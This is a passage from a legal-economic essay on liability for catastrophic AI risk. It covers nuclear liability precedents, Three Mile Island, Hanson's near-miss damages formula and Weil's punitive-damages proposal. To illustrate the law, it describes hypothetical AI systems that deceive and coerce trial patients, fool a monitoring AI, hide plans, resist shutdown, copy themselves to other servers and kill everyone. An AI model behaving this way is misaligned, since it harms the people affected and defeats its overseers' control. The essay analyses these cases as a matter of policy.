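Sharing the cost makes far more money available than most operators could find alone, but it weakens each operator's reason to be careful. After a $16.3 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $166 million as the owner of a well-run reactor a thousand miles away. That is about 1 percent of the damages, and the owner could spread it over nearly seven years. The fee for the federal indemnity did little to encourage care either. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the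 government calculated it by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. (He proposes a fee based on risk for AI developers.)

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it protects the industry from part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, and probably sooner than in an ordinary lawsuit. The United States has not had an accident large enough to test this, and damages there have never exceeded the first layer of insurance. In Japan, damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

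### What the insurers paid after Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a cooling pump stopped at the newer of the plant's two reactors. Winston & Strawn's *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), a presentation by a law firm with nuclear clients, describes what followed. The backup pumps couldn't help because their valves were closed, which the operators didn't know. A relief valve opened as designed but failed to close, so cooling water escaped and left the core uncovered. The governor told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Estimates of how many people left range from 100,000 to nearly 200,000. The threat of catastrophe had passed by 4 April.

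Insurers quickly paid about $1.4 million to 3,000 claimants for living expenses and lost wages. Some families later returned money they hadn't spent. Residents and businesses within 25 miles filed a class action within weeks, and a partial settlement in 1981 provided $20 million for economic losses and $5 million for a public health fund. Most businesses received two weeks' gross profits. In 1983, 10,993 people shared $2.35 million for evacuation costs and lost wages, or about $214 each. In 1985, 280 people shared $14.25 million for physical injury and emotional distress, or about $51,000 each.

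The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million in legal expenses. This was roughly half of the first layer, so the other operators never had to contribute.

Winston & Strawn conclude that the scheme worked as intended. It paid many people promptly for their losses, but no payment was based on the larger accident that the plant had avoided. The money for emotional distress came closest, since people had feared something much worse, but such damages depend on how much each person suffered, which may have little to do with how close the reactor came to disaster.

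If the way the owners ran the plant had created a 1 percent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima, the expected harm would have been roughly $900 million, ignoring inflation. That is more than twelve times what the insurers paid. If that accident had happened, the $560 million cap would have covered less than 1 percent of the damage.

The accident was still expensive for the plant's owners. Cleaning up the reactor cost $975 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for claims and lawyers. Property insurance covered $300 million of this and electricity customers paid about $125 million, while shareholders bore most of the rest. The plant's operators also sued the reactor's manufacturer for $4 billion, but settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). The owners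 suffered these losses because the near miss wrecked their own reactor, whereas an AI developer might still have a working model to sell after a near miss.

### Silkwood and the limit on punitive damages

More than 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation from Three Mile Island, and they wanted punitive damages as well as compensation. It was unclear whether a state could allow punitive damages against a nuclear operator, because only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court settled this in a case about a different plant.

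Karen Silkwood worked in a laboratory at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. Over three days in November 1974, monitors repeatedly detected plutonium on her body, and then in the apartment she shared with another employee. Many of her belongings had to be thrown away. She died in an unrelated car accident six days later, and her father sued on behalf of her estate. Kerr-McGee accepted that the plutonium came from its plant but alleged that she had removed it deliberately to embarrass the company. The jury rejected that allegation and awarded $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages.

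An appeal court cut the award to Karen Silkwood's estate to $5,000 for property damage. It held that the workers' compensation system covered her injuries and that federal law ruled out punitive damages. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling on punitive damages by five votes to four. The majority accepted that damages can act as a form of regulation, but found that Congress had expected state tort law, including punitive damages, to continue alongside federal safety rules, and had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was between them".

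Justice Blackmun pointed out in dissent that Congress had kept the states out of nuclear safety largely because they lacked technical expertise. He thought it made little sense to let a jury punish an operator for failing to follow whatever safety procedures the jury considered adequate. His objection would apply even more strongly to a jury estimating the chance that an AI system would have killed everyone, since engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

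The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether $10 million was too much, and Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million. The ruling helps anyone who wants state courts to charge AI developers for larger risks, because federal safety regulation does not automatically rule out punitive damages under state law. The Court did not address how to calculate them from a disaster that didn't happen. The judge in Oklahoma had told jurors they could award punitive damages for oppression, fraud or malice, which they could infer from extreme recklessness.

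In 1988, Congress barred courts from awarding punitive damages over a nuclear accident against anyone whose liability for that accident the federal government has agreed to cover. This rules out punitive damages entirely for contractors that the Department of Energy indemnifies. A Senate committee explained that, for commercial reactors, the ban applies only if the award would require money beyond the industry's two layers of coverage. The committee reasoned that taxpayers should not pay punitive damages.

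A commercial operator therefore still faces punitive damages after a small accident, but not after one that exhausts the industry's $16.3 billion. That fits Weil's proposal well, because he wants to attach punitive damages to small accidents. But in a nuclear case, other companies would pay much of a very large award. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted in *In re TMI* (1995) that if punitive damages came out of the second layer, "no one facility would be penalized more than another". A careless operator would then have little more reason than a careful one to fear the award.

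Large punitive awards could also use up money that injured people need. For this reason, a House subcommittee had wanted to prevent insurance and government funds from being used to pay punitive damages. The full committee dropped the idea because operators might then have faced unlimited liability themselves.

### How the radiation claims ended

The 1988 restriction didn't apply to the 1979 accident, so the Third Circuit let the Three Mile Island plaintiffs seek punitive damages under Pennsylvania law. They alleged that the owners had known about faulty equipment and had falsified reports on leaks. The court said a judge could give priority to compensation if the money ran short. But the plaintiffs had to prove that radiation from the plant had injured them before they could collect punitive damages.

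Since 1966, the Price-Anderson Act has made this kind of suit easier after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Operators must then give up several defences, including the argument that they were not at fault. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) found that Three Mile Island did not qualify because it did not meet the first criterion, a substantial release of radiation outside the site. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* reports that the group petitioned for the opposite finding in July 1979 and was refused more than 21 years later. Under this definition, how close a reactor came to disaster does not matter unless a substantial amount of radiation left the site.

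The finding that the accident was not an extraordinary occurrence may have defeated some plaintiffs' claims. In 1996 the Third Circuit rejected the claims of 42 people because they had missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline, according to ELR's *In re TMI* (1996). After an extraordinary occurrence, the owners might have had to waive any deadline shorter than ten years. Most of the other claims would probably have failed anyway, because the Act does not excuse plaintiffs from proving that the accident made them ill.

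The Three Mile Island plaintiffs had difficulty proving that they had received high doses of radiation. The American Nuclear Society puts the average dose within ten miles at eight millirem, about the same as a chest X-ray, and the highest individual dose at no more than 100 millirem. The plaintiffs' experts said people had received much more. The trial judge, Sylvia Rambo, chose ten claims as test cases, excluded most of this expert evidence and dismissed the whole litigation in June 1996. In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld her decision against the ten test plaintiffs but revived the other claims. She dismissed those too, and in *In re: TMI Cases Consolidated II* (2002) the Third Circuit agreed that the remaining plaintiffs' evidence had the same gaps.

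Scientists still disagreed about the health effects. AP's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* describes a 1990 Columbia University study that found the reported doses too low to explain extra cancers near the plant. A later University of North Carolina study of the same data found higher cancer rates downwind.

No court awarded punitive damages against the plant's owners. Once the injury claims failed, the allegations about faulty equipment and false reports no longer mattered to the litigation. The same could happen after an AI near miss. However strong the evidence that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could not award punitive damages unless a plaintiff first proved that the incident had caused an ordinary injury.

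### A $200 billion cap for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for the resulting harm, but they could argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused it or failed to limit it. Their liability would be *exclusive*, so victims could not sue other companies, such as a business that used the model. Trout thinks developers can prevent these accidents at the lowest cost, and that having one liable party would reduce litigation and keep premiums down.

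Developers would have to buy insurance, which Trout expects to make them more careful in ways that damages alone would not. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations. The industry's own insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. When executives at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it took its concerns to the board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

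Trout would cap developers' liability because he thinks that insurance premiums would otherwise be prohibitive and that AI may benefit many people besides its developers. He gives $200 billion, about twelve times the nuclear cap, as an example of a cap that could be raised much further without making developers much more careful.

One objection is that a cap removes any reason to prevent losses above it. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, so it is worth taking. But if liability were capped at $200 billion, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, and the developer would have no purely financial reason to pay for it.

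Trout replies that developers' liability is already limited to what they can pay. In the same example, a developer with $20 billion and no insurance would save only $10 million by taking the precaution. A higher cap with compulsory insurance would be a clear improvement, provided someone sold the insurance. But he later estimated that no company could assemble more than about $20 billion of cover, a tenth of the proposed cap. He suggests that insurers would have to pool their money, and that the government might cover strictly uninsurable risks.

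He also replies that spending on safety against very rare, very large disasters is probably *inelastic*, meaning that it would hardly rise if the potential liability did. He thinks developers facing a much higher cap would cut back their activity without taking more care over the rest. He offers no data for this. It could be true if developers soon run out of precautions they know how to take, but it would be false if many precautions resembled the one in the example, which a $2 trillion cap would make worth buying.

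Reducing activity may also be the right response to a very dangerous system. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the only effective precaution is not to train or release it, which is the decision Weil most wants liability to influence. Trout counts reduced activity as a drawback because he expects large public benefits from AI. Whether his cap is too low therefore depends partly on whether the projects a higher cap would discourage are worth their risk.

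Trout's definition covers events that could easily have been catastrophic, so it would include an AI accident like Three Mile Island. The victims would not need to prove negligence, which would make their case easier than that of the people in Pennsylvania. But the developer would still pay only for the harm that occurred. To charge for the larger risk too, a court would need a way to calculate that risk and to decide how much to add to each victim's claim.

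## Charging for a near miss: the formulas of Hanson and Weil

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may still have plenty of money after a small accident. If a court charged it more than the small accident cost, the extra might make up for what it could not pay after a catastrophe. James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman studied extra damages and insolvency in general in *Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency* (1994), and later in *Do punitive damages promote deterrence?*.

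Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $1 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of causing one that costs $100 billion. The table compares the expected harm with what the developer can expect to pay, in millions of dollars.

| | Small accident | Large accident | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Expected payment with compensatory damages only | 10 | 10 | 20 |
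| Expected payment if the small accident costs the developer $10 billion | 100 | 10 | 110 |

If the developer has to pay ten times the harm after the small accident, its expected payment equals the expected harm. A precaution that halves both risks is then worth $55 million to the developer, the same as its value to society. Without the extra damages, it would be worth $10 million to the developer.

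But extra damages can make the developer take the wrong precautions. Halving only the chance of the small accident saves the developer $50 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, while halving only the chance of the large one saves it $5 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. The developer would also lose everything in either accident, so it has no financial reason to stop a small one from growing into a large one. Extra damages therefore work best when the same precautions prevent both accidents and the developer can pay the award without going bankrupt.

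### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed extra damages for AI near misses in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it. In Hanson's scenario, a system working on its own improvement finds a huge and unusual innovation that other projects lack. It becomes an agent with broad goals, and its values change radically as it grows. Its owners notice nothing worrying until it can resist them or hide its plans, and then it kills everyone.

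Hanson was less worried about this than some people. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low, so that people didn't have to agree on the risk first. He thought near misses should be much more common than catastrophes, because so many things have to go wrong in the scenario. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being capable enough to do much damage. If owners had to pay more for a closer miss, they would work harder to prevent near misses, and Hanson expected much of that work to prevent the catastrophe too.

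His formula is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*.

*D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* and *F* are numbers for policymakers to choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. The exponent *k* (Hanson calls it *N*) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
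- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Hanson did not suggest values for *M* and *F*. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and the victims lost $10 million. The owner would owe $33 million if one condition contributed, $891 million if four did, and about $72 billion if all eight did. Because of *M*, a system that met all eight conditions and did almost no damage would still cost its owner about $6.6 billion.

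Hanson would make this liability strict and require owners to carry insurance. In June 2024 he added that victims should not receive all the money and the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for warning that AI could cause extinction, said that if countries enforced the rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". In a LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability*, the writer at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, the writer preferred it to a ban or a pause, and wanted the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

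On AXRP, Weil said that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubted it would do so by much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury might have to decide whether a system that wrote some of its own training code was improving itself. With *F* at 3, that one decision would triple the damages. Weil also found the formula arbitrary and saw no good reason to give all eight conditions equal weight.

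A larger problem is that the formula leaves out the probability and size of the catastrophe. If two developers meet the same four conditions and do the same harm, they pay the same amount, even if one took a thousand times as much risk. Hanson might count this as an advantage, since he didn't want the policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. But somebody has to choose *F*, and it is hard to see how they could without one. If *F* is 1.5 instead of 3, the damages for meeting all eight conditions fall from $72 billion to $282 million.

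Weil would welcome a simple formula if it gave roughly the right answers and juries could easily find the inputs, but he did not think anyone knew how to write one yet. He thought a legislature could require juries to use such a formula, though judges probably wouldn't require it.

### Weil's clinical trial

Weil's proposal ties the damages directly to the risk. His January 2024 draft combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. According to its abstract, he also considered having courts take a broad view of which harms a developer could foresee, and paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. A later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. His February 2026 talk still included all three main parts of the proposal, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for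 Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, it deceives some and coerces others into taking part instead of telling the people in charge. In the version in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), it also fools a less capable but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue.

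The system was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers wanted. Weil thinks everyone was lucky to find out this way. Perhaps the system's only goal was to finish this one trial, or it poorly understood its own situation. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The developer presumably believed the system was aligned, since it released it, but probably could not have been confident that any failure would be small. Weil accepts that a developer who could show good reason for such confidence may not have risked anything very bad.

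In Weil's 2024 example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so their compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, which the patients split equally as punitive damages of $20 million each. The developer pays 201 times the harm it caused, because the patients' injuries were a small part of the harm it risked.

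### The formula

When plaintiffs have different injuries, some of them may have more to do with the catastrophic risk than others. Weil gives a formula for dividing the money among them in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

- *S* is one plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected uncompensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
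- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uncompensable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10 percent is a fifth of 50 percent.

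Suppose releasing the clinical-trial system created a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people. At $10 million a life, *N* is $80 billion. Patients whom the system deceived lost $30 million. Their injuries have an elasticity of 0.8, because a developer that could stop its system from deceiving people would also have removed much of the danger. Other patients lost $20 million because the system miscalculated their doses. Their injuries have an elasticity of 0.2, because better arithmetic would do little to prevent extinction.

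The average elasticity is 0.56 if each dollar of harm counts equally. For now, let *CT* be the $50 million of harm that occurred.

| | Deceived patients | Patients given wrong doses | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Share of the harm (*CP*/*CT*) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Elasticity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 (average) |
| Punitive damages | $68.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $80 billion |

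The average must account for the size of each loss. If the jury used the simple average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5, the awards would add up to $89.6 billion, more than *N*.

A patient who lost $100,000 would receive about $229 million in punitive damages if the loss came from deception, and about $57 million if it came from a wrong dose. Neither amount closely reflects what the patient suffered. Most of the money could go to a safety fund instead of to the patient, as long as somebody still had enough reason to sue.

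Weil's formula uses elasticity only to divide the money. If all the patients had received wrong doses, *EP* and *EA* would both be 0.2, their ratio would be 1, and the developer would still owe $80 billion. That seems hard to reconcile with Weil's comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), where he said that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

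To follow that principle, a court could multiply by *EP* alone, without dividing by the average. The deceived patients would then receive $38.4 billion and the others $6.4 billion. The award would no longer add up to *N*, but an arithmetic mistake would be much less likely to bankrupt a developer.

### Expected harm or actual harm

Weil defines *CT* as the compensable harm the defendant's actions could be expected to cause. But when he explains how a jury would estimate it, he writes that the system would presumably come off the market after a near miss, so the jury would only need to work out how much harm the system had "actually done". His example with 100 patients also divides the punitive damages according to the harm that occurred.

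The two amounts are the same only if the near miss was certain to happen. Suppose that when the developer released the system, it had a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss costing $50 million and a 90 percent chance of causing no compensable harm. The expected compensable harm was $5 million. Dividing by $5 million instead of $50 million makes every award ten times as large.

| | *CT* is the harm that occurred | *CT* is the harm expected beforehand |
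|---|---|---|
| *CT* | $50 million | $5 million |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| Chance of a near miss | 10% | 10% |
| Expected punitive damages | $8 billion | $80 billion |

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the definition based on expected harm achieves this. If a developer would pay $80 billion after a near miss but has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, it can ignore nine-tenths of *N*. The larger award corrects this as Polinsky and Shavell's formula does, with a multiplier of 10 (one divided by the 10 percent chance of a near miss). Richard Craswell calls this the "multiplier principle" in *Deterrence and Damages*.

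The definition of *CT* also affects whether a developer can save money by suppressing the warning signs. Suppose the developer trains the system to stop deceiving patients in ways they would notice, which halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the extinction risk unchanged. If *CT* is the actual harm, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $8 billion to $4 billion. If *CT* is the expected harm, *CT* falls to $2.5 million, the award after a near miss doubles to $1.6 trillion, and expected punitive damages stay at $80 billion.

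Weil says that reducing compensable harm without reducing *N* would not lower a developer's expected punitive damages, unless the developer could eliminate compensable harm altogether. With these numbers, his claim is true only if *CT* is the expected harm. The jury would then have to estimate the probability of the near miss as well as that of the extinction.

### What the developer can pay

An award of $800 billion would be almost as large as investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March 2026. A developer would probably be worth more to its creditors after a near miss than after a catastrophe, because the courts and its customers and investors would still exist. But the award itself could bankrupt the developer, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem.

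The next table assumes that a developer can pay at most $100 billion and that the chance of a near miss is 10 percent. It counts only the eight billion people now alive. Dollar amounts are in billions, and the last two columns show what the developer can expect to pay in punitive damages.

| Chance of extinction | *N* | Award, using actual harm | Award, using expected harm | Expected payment, using actual harm | Expected payment, using expected harm |
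|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 | 8 | 80 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 80 | 80 | 800 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 | 10 | 10 |

The expected payment never rises above $10 billion, which is 10 percent of what the developer can pay. It reaches that ceiling when the chance of extinction is one in eight million if courts use the expected harm, or one in 800,000 if they use the actual harm. Above that level, a developer could make extinction a hundred times more likely without increasing its expected payment.

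Counting future people lowers the risk at which the ceiling is reached. For a one-in-a-million risk, including future births at a 3 percent annual discount rate raises *N* from $80 billion to $123 billion, more than this developer could pay under either definition.

On AXRP, Weil conceded that if the chance of an existential catastrophe had been 50 percent, the award would be too big to collect. He added that there would certainly be cases in which a reasonable person would have put the risk at one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million. For extinction, the award would also be uncollectable at one in 100 or one in 1,000. At $10 million a life, a one-in-1,000 chance makes *N* $80 trillion, about 94 times OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The full award could therefore be collected only for very small risks of extinction.

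The approach works much better for smaller catastrophes. A 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster adds $2 billion to the damages, or $20 billion if the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening. A developer with $100 billion could pay either amount. Compensatory damages would cover at most a tenth of such a disaster, so the punitive damages would give the developer much more reason to be careful.

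Even at the ceiling, punitive damages would give the developer a strong reason to prevent a near miss. A 10 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm costs it $5 million in expectation without them and about $10 billion with them. But its expected bill would then depend only on the chance of a near miss. Work to prevent one might also make a catastrophe less likely, which would benefit everyone. But if correcting arithmetic or making the system's deceptions harder to notice were enough to avoid near misses, the developer could spend the money on that instead.

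If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it, Weil thinks a plaintiff could potentially sue all three. Most states would let the plaintiff collect the whole judgment from any of them. But he estimates that sharing liability this way would raise the largest payable award by less than a factor of ten. A developer might also keep most of its assets out of reach. Weil points out in *The limits of liability* (2024) that a court may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. An American developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, and the prospect of enormous punitive damages would give it more reason to try.

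### Estimating the risk

Juries already estimate compensatory damages, so they would be familiar with *CP*, but not with *N* or the elasticities. Weil suggests that experts who test AI models could estimate *N* by looking at specific ways the system might have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that the system would have done it if it could.

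Suppose the experts find a 1 percent chance that the clinical-trial system could have designed and released a virus that killed everyone, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would have done so if it could. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which amounts to $80 billion in expected harm. They also find a 10 percent chance that it could have caused a $2 trillion failure of the power grid, again with a one-in-10,000 chance that it would have. That adds $20 million. The total is a lower bound, because the system might have caused a catastrophe in some way the experts didn't consider.

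In this example, *N* depends almost entirely on the estimated one-in-10,000 chance. Testers can find out whether a system knows how to alter a virus by giving it related tasks, but they can't measure a one-in-10,000 tendency to kill everyone by watching how often it happens. Weil suggests indirect evidence, such as whether the system seeks power, deceives people, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems. Such evidence could show that one model is more dangerous than another, but turning it into a probability would take a good deal of judgment.

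The jury would estimate the risk as of the time the developer decided to train or release the system. It would ask how large a reasonable person would have thought the risk was, given what the developer knew or should have known. If the estimate used only what the developer knew, a developer could reduce *N* by not testing its system.

Weil has two reasons for not using the probability of catastrophe as estimated after the near miss. The failure makes it more likely that the system was misaligned all along, but the developer will now probably recall and retrain it, so this system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer had neither fact when it made its decision. The near miss can help experts choose which catastrophes to investigate, but Weil writes that it should not change their estimates of how likely those catastrophes were.

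On AXRP he was less strict. He said a jury could learn something from how the system had failed, as long as it didn't make too much of it, because the failure might reveal what the developer knew or should have known. For instance, if the system deceived patients within a week, a short test before release would probably have caught it. But if nobody could have predicted the deception, the jury is supposed to ignore it when estimating the risk, which would be hard after weeks of hearing about it. If a reasonable estimate at the time was one in a million and the jury chose one in 10,000 in hindsight, *N* would rise from $80 billion to $8 trillion.

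Weil accepts that *N* may not have one correct value, and would let the jury choose any estimate a reasonable person could have reached. For extinction, reasonable estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. He gives less guidance on how to estimate elasticity. Experts would have to estimate how a precaution the developer never took would have affected both the patients' injuries and a catastrophe that didn't happen.

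### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout, who proposed the $200 billion liability cap, raises several practical objections to Weil's plan. One is that compensable harms correlated with the uninsurable risk may be hard to find. An arithmetic mistake in a drug dose has little to do with extinction, and a system capable of killing everyone might not make small mistakes that reveal its intentions.

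Weil replies that the plan can work with few near misses, as long as each dangerous system is highly likely to produce one before it causes a catastrophe and its developer expects this. If that expectation made developers careful enough, nobody would have to pay. He thinks a system might fail in a small way because it pursues only a short-term goal and has no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. Another might scam people online to build up resources, take over the server it runs on, and harm some people before its owners shut it down. He admits that the plan works badly for dangers that are unlikely to produce a near miss first.

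Some near misses might also stay hidden. A developer that found its system secretly copying itself to another company's servers would have a reason to hide it, since disclosure could cost billions. If half of all near misses never reached a court, the award in the rest would have to double to keep the expected payment the same.

Trout next objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and would leave out much of the available information. Weil replies that juries already hear experts from both sides and put numbers on things as hard to measure as pain and suffering. A judge can overturn an award that no reasonable jury could have reached. Weil argues that individual awards can be wildly inaccurate as long as they are not biased on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He also agreed with his interviewer that ten cases would be better for deterrence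 than one, since the errors would partly cancel out.

That argument works only when the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion, so the average is the correct $80 billion. A developer with $100 billion would pay $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of $60 billion. The jury is unbiased, but the developer still expects to pay a quarter less than it should, because bankruptcy limits what it pays when the jury overestimates without raising what it pays when the jury underestimates.

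Weil's other reply is that anyone who makes AI risk policy has to estimate the risk, if only implicitly. A regulator deciding how strict a safety rule should be needs some idea of how much harm it would prevent, and also has to know which precautions work. A jury doesn't have to know how to make a system safe, and it decides after seeing the system fail. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem, but it is weaker against Trout, who proposes a fee based on a survey of many experts, which should produce less erratic estimates than a single jury.

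Trout also thinks the threat of punitive damages would send developers "a very oblique and noisy signal". A developer would have to guess which injuries might lead to a lawsuit, how closely a jury would connect them to a catastrophe, and how much credit it would get for its precautions. He suspects some developers would consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

With an $80 billion award and a 10 percent chance of a near miss, lawyers who reduced the developer's chance of losing by 10 percentage points would save it $800 million in expectation. The developer could wait to hire most of them until somebody sued. Safety research that halved the extinction risk would save it $4 billion in expectation, but only if a jury later believed that the research had worked. The developer would have to pay for the research in advance, whether or not a near miss ever happened. Better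 tests of a system's safety would make the research more likely to look like the better investment.

Weil counts the lack of specific instructions as an advantage. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't write down the necessary steps. A developer that expected to pay for the risk would have a reason to look for them itself, or to wait six months for better methods before releasing a system. This depends on the developer taking the risk seriously. If its leaders think extinction is impossible, they may also expect no near misses and ignore the threat of punitive damages. That is one reason Weil wants compulsory insurance, since an insurer would have to estimate the risk itself before selling a policy.

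Trout's remaining objection is that no court has ever used punitive damages this way, and that the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution may not allow it.

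## Whether a jury may punish for harm that did not happen

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking anyone's property without due process. The US Supreme Court reads it as limiting both the size of punitive damages and how courts decide them. The Court developed most of these limits between 1993 and 2007, in disputes over an oil lease, a repainted car, an insurance claim and a smoker's death. None of these cases involved a catastrophe, but in each the Court had to decide how far a jury can look beyond the plaintiff's own loss, and Weil's formula requires a jury to look far beyond it.

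### $10 million for a $19,000 loss

In 1985, TXO, a large oil and gas company, agreed to drill on a tract of land in West Virginia and to pay 22 percent of the revenue to Alliance Resources, which controlled the drilling rights. TXO then tried to reduce its payments by casting doubt on Alliance's title. It paid a coal company $6,000 for a worthless deed, tried to get a former holder of the coal rights to sign a false affidavit, and filed a lawsuit it knew was frivolous. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending the suit. The jury awarded Alliance that amount plus $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

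In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court let the award stand. Justice Stevens wrote that a court could consider the harm TXO's scheme would have done if it had worked, as well as "the possible harm to other victims" if similar behaviour continued. Alliance estimated its royalties at $5 million to $8.3 million, and Stevens thought the award acceptable even if the true figure was $1 million. He quoted an example from the West Virginia court, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and hits only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award $10 for the glasses and thousands of dollars to teach him to be careful.

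An AI near miss closely resembles that gunshot, so this decision helps Weil most. But Stevens's discussion of potential harm lacked a majority, because only two other justices joined it. TXO had also set out to cheat Alliance, whereas the developer in Weil's clinical trial did not plan for its system to deceive anyone. A man who fires into a crowd will probably hit somebody, which is not true of a developer that runs a one-in-a-million risk.

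### Three guideposts and a repainted car

Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, paid about $40,000 for a new BMW. Nine months later he learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs that cost less than 3 percent of a car's price. The jury found that Gore had lost $4,000 and awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars that BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive damages.

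In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the remaining $2 million by five votes to four. The majority held that a defendant is entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, as well as of what conduct could lead to one. It gave three guideposts for deciding whether an award is too high:

- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff
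- how the award compares with the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct

BMW had not endangered anyone and had followed the strictest state disclosure law then in force. The award was 500 times Gore's loss, while the maximum fine under Alabama's consumer protection law was $2,000. The majority distinguished *TXO* because the award in that case was no more than 10 times the harm Alliance had narrowly avoided. It also held that Alabama could punish BMW only to protect people in Alabama. The Alabama Supreme Court later reduced the award to $50,000.

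### Single-digit ratios

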